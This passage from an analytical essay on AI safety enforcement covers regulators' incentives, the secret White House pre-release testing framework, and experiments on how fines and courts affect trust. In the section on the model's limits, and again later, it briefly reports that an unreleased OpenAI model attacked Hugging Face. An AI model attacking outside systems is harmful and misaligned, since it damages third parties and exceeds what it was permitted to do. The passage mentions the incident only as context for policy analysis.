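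Bounties are dangerous because the regulator sometimes punishes honest developers. Suppose 10 of 100 developers cheat, and the regulator punishes each cheat with probability *p* = 0.25 and each honest developer with probability *q* = 0.05. On average it will punish 2.5 cheats and 4.5 honest developers, so if it earns a bounty for every sanction, most of its bounties will reward mistakes. A government should pay only for cases that survive an appeal, and perhaps take money back for those that don't.

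Users also cannot easily judge a regulator by its record of fines. A regulator that has imposed none in a year may have deterred all violations, missed them, or never looked for them. To tell which, users would need to know how many investigations it opened, what tests it ran, and how often a second team found something it had missed.

The model has other limits. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies, or the possibility that a company moves to a country with weaker rules. It assumes many regulators that copy one another's successful habits, whereas California has one Attorney General. It also gives people who don't use AI a payoff of zero, which implies that they are safe from it. But OpenAI's unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, and the attack didn't depend on Hugging Face trusting the model. The public can punish a regulator by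 withdrawing trust, but doing so doesn't protect people from the worst dangers.

### What real enforcers stand to gain or lose

Money and expertise determine the cost of enforcement, *c_R*. Evaluators need much the same hardware and staff as developers, and must compete with them for both. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build up their own testing capacity and subsidise promising evaluators. Otherwise, each generation of models may require a larger testing budget, raising the cost until enforcement is no longer worth it.

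Low fines can weaken a regulator's reason to enforce. If an investigation under SB 53 cost California $3 million and ended in the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the state would lose $2 million. The case might still be worth bringing for its effect on other developers, but an official with a tight budget and easier cases to win may put it off.

A regulator may also come to serve the companies it oversees, which political scientists call capture. This can happen without bribery if officials hope for a job in the industry, depend on companies for information, or hear from them more than from anyone else. Large developers will pay the operating costs of New York's new office, which protects it from underfunding by the legislature. But if five companies paid equal shares and one left the state, the office would lose a fifth of its income unless the other four paid more.

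A regulator is easier to tempt away from enforcing when the public cannot see its work well. Let *s* be the chance that users recognise a lax regulator, minus the chance that they mistake a diligent one for lax. When everyone trusts and complies, the regulator gains *s* × *b_R* − *c_R* by enforcing, where *b_R* is its funding and *c_R* is the cost of enforcement. With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, a regulator whose record is perfectly visible (*s* = 1) gains 3.5, so it would take a favour worth more than that to make it stop. If *s* is 0.2, it gains only 0.3, and a much smaller favour is enough. If *s* is below 0.125, the regulator loses by enforcing and would stop without any favour.

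Developers as a group should want *s* to be high. In the example, when a customer distrusts the regulator, a developer loses a sale worth 4, eight times the cost of complying. But each developer would still prefer a regulator that is lenient with it and strict with its rivals.

Political pressure can push an enforcer to punish the wrong company as well as to spare a guilty one. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled on the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk to national security. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge found no credible threat behind the designation and concluded that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration's position in contract negotiations. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026)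 quotes the judge calling the government's actions "illegal and baseless".

That dispute was about a contract, not a safety claim, but other developers will have drawn conclusions from it. If a company can suffer for criticising officials however carefully it tests its models, *q* rises and careful testing protects it less. Developers may also become reluctant to report problems that would embarrass the government. The ruling helps because a court that strikes down such measures lowers *q* again, but only after the company has been harmed for a while.

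### The testing framework nobody outside can read

The White House met its August 1, 2026 deadline to finish a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. It would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four federal bodies on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get access, without legislation or outside oversight. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two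 dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked for publication.

By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as revealing the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. But on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, withheld all 30 records it had found in response, 60 pages in total, despite the September agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

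Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of what it withheld. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. A draft executive order, also seven pages long, is the only record the government cites on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government's grounds for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether those grounds are valid.

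Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A list of trusted partners may reveal a company's customers, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. Neither reason clearly justifies withholding the rules on which models need a review, what happens to a model that does badly, or how a company can appeal. The government could publish those rules, along with how many models it has tested and how many it has delayed, and keep the tests secret.

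Without that information, *s* is close to zero. Federal testers may be excellent, but the public has little way to tell them from testers who approve everything, so how careful they are doesn't affect how much the public trusts them. Rival developers can't use the framework to reassure one another either.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described federal interventions in one company after another without clear rules. If officials delay one developer's model for three weeks and approve its rival's in three days, the reason may be real danger or the president's recent displeasure with the delayed company. A published rule would at least let that company, a judge or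 a journalist ask which clause the company had failed to meet.

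## Whether enforcement earns public trust

Whether people trust a developer depends on what they notice and how they interpret it, so they may distrust one that a diligent regulator has given them good reason to trust, or trust one that nobody has ever inspected. Someone who hears that a company has paid a fine may conclude that the authorities are doing their job, or that the whole industry lies. The best evidence on how penalties affect trust comes from experiments with students and parents. None of these experiments concerned AI, but several distinguish how much people relied on others from how reliable those others were.

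### A game with unreliable courts

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, had 154 people at Berkeley and Harvard play a game about contracts. The first player could stay out, which gave both players 50 cents, or enter a contract and rely on the second player to keep it. If the second player kept it, each got $1.50. If the second player broke it, a card draw decided whether a court would enforce it. If the court did, the first player still got $1.50 and the second got $1.20 after legal costs. If it didn't, the first player got 20 cents and the second got $2.50.

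The players knew whether the chance of enforcement was 10, 50 or 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, cheating brought $1.33 on average, so honesty paid better. At 10 per cent, a first player could expect only 33 cents from a cheat, and therefore had to think hard about whether to enter at all. At 50 per cent, cheating brought $1.85 on average, but a first player who was certain to be cheated could still expect 85 cents, which was better than staying out. Each group played three rounds at one of these levels and then six rounds at 10 per cent. In the groups that changed partners every round, the results were:

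| Chance of enforcement | First players who entered | Contracts kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, first three rounds | 41 of 81 | 21 of 41 |
| 50%, first three rounds | 78 of 84 | 25 of 78 |
| 90%, first three rounds | 42 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| 10%, last round | 34 of 69 | 26 of 34 |

With a 50 per cent chance of enforcement, nearly all the first players relied on their partners, and about two thirds of the partners cheated. It made sense for the first players to do so because the court compensated them in full whenever it stepped in, whereas the fines in AI safety laws go to the state. If the court had only fined the cheat, entering would have been profitable only when more than 23 per cent of partners kept their contracts. If cheated players had also lost $5 instead of receiving 20 cents, the figure would have been about 85 per cent. People who become less cautious because they have heard that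 lying about AI safety is illegal would be acting like the first players, but without the prospect of compensation.

Bohnet and colleagues attribute the better behaviour under weak enforcement to the first players' caution. When people enter contracts only with partners who seem honest, honest partners get more business, so honesty becomes more profitable and spreads. The share of contracts kept rose from 41 per cent in the first round after the switch to 77 per cent in the last. Of the 69 second players, 33 went from cheating to keeping their contracts under weak enforcement, and none of them went back.

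This is a poor argument for weak AI laws. Even in the last round, 35 of the 69 first players stayed out and only 26 pairs completed an honest deal, compared with 36 of 42 under strong enforcement. Much of the public can't stay out of the risks from AI. The explanation also assumes that people can recognise an honest partner. Bohnet and colleagues show in an appendix that when the signs of honesty are too unreliable, cheats do better than honest people even under weak enforcement. Safety claims that outsiders can't check fit that case much better.

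The groups were also small, and only one started with strong enforcement. At Berkeley, players honored only one contract in eight during the first three rounds of weak enforcement, so any benefit took time to appear. The result for middling enforcement is more useful for AI, because a law can be strong enough to make the public less careful but too weak to make developers honest.

### Fines for late parents

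A penalty can also make the people it applies to less reliable. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they didn't. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

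These six centres averaged 8 late pickups a week before the fine, about 16 while it applied, and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The four centres that never introduced a fine went from 10 to about 8. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a follow-up by the same researchers, again found that lateness increased with the fine and did not fall when it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

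Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine than on the popular reading that it turned a moral duty into a service parents could buy. Their contract with the centre didn't mention lateness, so a parent who was often late risked an unknown consequence, perhaps even losing the child's place. Once the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels, parents had reason to think that this was the worst that could happen, and they remembered it after the fine was removed. The researchers don't claim that every fine works this way, and they think a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

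A French town got the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 municipal centres in January 2013, and late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had set up a working group that included parents, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features for the drop, but they compared one year with the next and can't say how much each feature contributed.

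The maximum penalty in California's SB 53 could affect developers the way the 10-shekel fine for late pickup affected parents at daycares in Haifa. Before the law, a company that misled the public about catastrophic risk couldn't know how the state would respond. Now it might mistake the maximum fine of $1 million per violation for the full price, even though California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws and asks for much more than a fine. A legislature can prevent this mistake by making clear that the fine comes on top of other liability, and by adding a counterpart to excluding a child from daycare, such as the power to suspend a model.

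Asking the parents for their views may also have mattered. *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of experiments, finds that laws imposed from outside tend to reduce people's motivation to trust, while laws adopted by referendum tend to increase cooperation. This is hard to copy in AI policy because the people who must obey the law differ from those who need to trust it. Developers who help write a rule may follow it more willingly, but the public may reasonably suspect that they weakened it, since technology companies took part in the discussions that preceded the cut in SB 53's maximum penalty. In a referendum, the law wouldn't bind most voters, and it is unclear whether voting for it would make them trust the companies more.

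### When the penalty goes away

A penalty can reduce people's trust in one another even when it works. *Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder et al., 2006) reports three experiments with groups whose members could each gain by leaving the others to contribute. Some groups had a penalty for failing to cooperate, which the researchers later removed. Members of these groups then trusted one another less than members of groups that had never had a penalty. The penalty also undermined cooperation where trust had been high at the start.

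The loss of trust rests partly on a sensible inference. Suppose 60 of 100 companies would test their models carefully without any law, and the other 40 would not. With no law, an observer who sees a company testing carefully knows it is one of the 60. If a large fine makes the other 40 test carefully too, the observer can no longer tell which companies would have done so anyway, and the chance that any given company would is still 60 per cent.

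In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (2005), Mulder and colleagues found that having a sanctioning system made people more pessimistic about achieving a good result together. They suggest that such a system can create the need for itself, so installing one may be irreversible. Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found in two laboratory experiments that cooperation dropped significantly after a system of rewards and punishments was removed. A moral appeal produced as much cooperation as the system did, and its effect was more likely to last.

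Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the drop in cooperation. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) put 200 Japanese students into groups of four and gave each student 20 points a round to keep or to contribute to a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally. In half of the groups, anyone who contributed too little lost 12 points. After five rounds the researchers abolished the punishment and the groups played five more. Average contributions were:

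| | Rounds 1 to 5 | Rounds 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Punishment, then none** | 14.1 | 7.7 |
| **No punishment at any time** | 8.5 | 5.7 |

Contributions fell by almost half when the punishment ended, but at 7.7 they were still no lower than the 5.7 in groups that had never had it, and that difference could be chance. Mizuno and Shimizu concede that the unpunished groups cooperated so little that they may have had little goodwill to damage. They also suggest that the order of events matters. In their earlier experiment, players began with five rounds without punishment, and introducing punishment and then removing it did no harm. Players who have seen others cooperate freely may keep giving them credit for it.

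Frontier developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, but the public saw them keep their voluntary commitments unevenly. If Congress overrode the state laws, people might trust developers less than they did before 2026. Posten's *Vertical Trust Maintains Cooperation* finds that an authority can prevent the usual decline in cooperation by telling players that it trusts them. A government that expressed confidence in the industry while repealing an AI safety law might encourage companies to behave well, but the same message could easily alarm the public.

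### Whether penalties replace trust or help it grow

These experiments support the view that penalties replace trust in people's character with assurance about their incentives. Another view is that trust and penalties reinforce each other. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. In each study, players could contribute to a common fund and then pay to reduce the earnings of anyone in their group, typically giving up one unit to take away three. The option to punish raised contributions more in societies where people generally trusted one another. In one set of experiments in the review, the effect was 1.12 standard deviations in Denmark and 0.33 in Turkey, with no clear effect in Greece.

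Balliet and Van Lange suggest that free riders in a high-trust society feel guilty when others punish them, while those in a low-trust society are more likely to feel angry. In some places, players even punish those who contribute the most. But fellow players, not a state, did the punishing, and the 18 societies studied differ in many ways besides trust.

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, varied trust and enforcement separately, which gives a better idea of cause and effect. They put 629 people into markets of seven employers and ten workers, usually for 15 rounds. Employers offered a wage and asked for a certain effort, but workers who accepted could make as little effort as they liked. Before the start, the researchers showed some employers real results from the most encouraging earlier session available, in which workers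 had repaid high wages with hard work. Other employers saw results from the least encouraging session, in which workers had made little effort at any wage.

The effect of trust depended on the rules of the market:

| Rules | What trusting employers did | Effect of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Employers could break their wage promises, and nobody could recognise past partners | Promised high wages and kept the promise 13 per cent of the time | None on the gains from trade |
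| Employers had to pay the promised wage | Paid more, lost money by it on average, and slowly cut wages | Temporary |
| As above, and employers could recognise workers they had hired before | Found the good workers and kept paying them well | Large and stable, apart from a drop near the end |

In the second setting, trusting employers relied on people more than the rules justified and took many rounds to correct this. In the third, better enforcement did little for employers who began with low trust. They had the same legal tools as the trusting employers but hardly used them. They offered low wages from the beginning and got low effort in return, which seemed to confirm their distrust.

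Something similar could happen with AI. A hospital that assumes every developer lies will avoid them all and never find out which ones keep their promises. In the experiment, a graph from one old session was enough to change how a market behaved for the rest of the experiment. The attack on Hugging Face is far more memorable than a graph, and it may shape opinions of developers that had nothing to do with it.

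Bartling and colleagues overcame this problem in a further version of the experiment, which let employers who had seen the discouraging example look up the results of every worker with a contract, not only those they had hired themselves. The researchers conclude that enforcement this strong can substitute for trust. A public register of developers' kept and broken commitments would be a rough equivalent, but less informative, because an employer in the experiment got a result after every deal, while a developer that has cut corners may go for years without an accident.

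In the public's relationship with an AI company, assurance probably matters more than faith in the company's character. In Mulder's experiments, the penalty spoiled goodwill that group members might otherwise have had for each other. The public has no such tie to a frontier developer, whose managers, owners and policies can all change within a year. A penalty destroys less goodwill where people expect little kindness from each other. *Sanctioning and trustworthiness across ethnic groups* (Bartoš and Levely, 2018) offers some support for this from Afghanistan, where sanctions increased cooperation more between ethnic groups than within them.

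Character still matters inside the company. An engineer who used to check the monitoring system every evening because she worried about it may, once there is a legal checklist, check only what it requires. If that happened widely, companies would meet the legal minimum but lose some of the extra care. A regulator could limit this loss by counting voluntary precautions in a company's favor when it sets a penalty, which would give the company a reason to keep encouraging them.

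### Why the same fine can reassure or alarm

A fine is evidence about both how often developers cheat and how well the regulator catches them. Its effect on a reasonable person's trust depends on which of these the person was unsure about.

Suppose Anna thinks the regulator is equally likely to be vigilant or lax. If it is vigilant, 10 per cent of developers cheat and it catches half of them. If it is lax, 20 per cent cheat and it catches 5 per cent of them. Any given developer therefore has a 5 per cent chance of a fine under a vigilant regulator and a 1 per cent chance under a lax one. If Anna picks a developer at random and then reads that the regulator has fined it, she should become 83 per cent sure that the regulator is vigilant. Her estimate of the share of cheats among the other developers should fall from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent.

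Ben is sure that the regulator catches half of the cheats, but he thinks it equally likely that 5 per cent or 40 per cent of developers cheat. The same fine makes him 89 per cent sure of the higher figure, and his estimate of the share who cheat rises from 22.5 per cent to about 36 per cent. Anna and Ben both reasoned correctly from the same news, but it made her more trusting and him more suspicious.

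A regulator can publish its inspection results as well as its fines. If it announces that it inspected 40 commitments and found one broken, Ben learns that violations are rare. If it had found 15, he would be right to worry, and the regulator shouldn't try to reassure him. Anna would also want to know how the regulator chose the 40, since a lax one could pick the easy cases. Regulators may be tempted to announce only the fines, because a large penalty makes a better headline than inspections that found no violations.

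Relying on disclosure rules and penalties for public trust assumes that people believe the regulator. *Corrupt third parties undermine trust and prosocial behaviour between people* reports that a dishonest enforcer also damages people's trust in each other. If the public thinks that officials punish companies for political reasons, people can learn little about a company's honesty from either a fine or a clean record.
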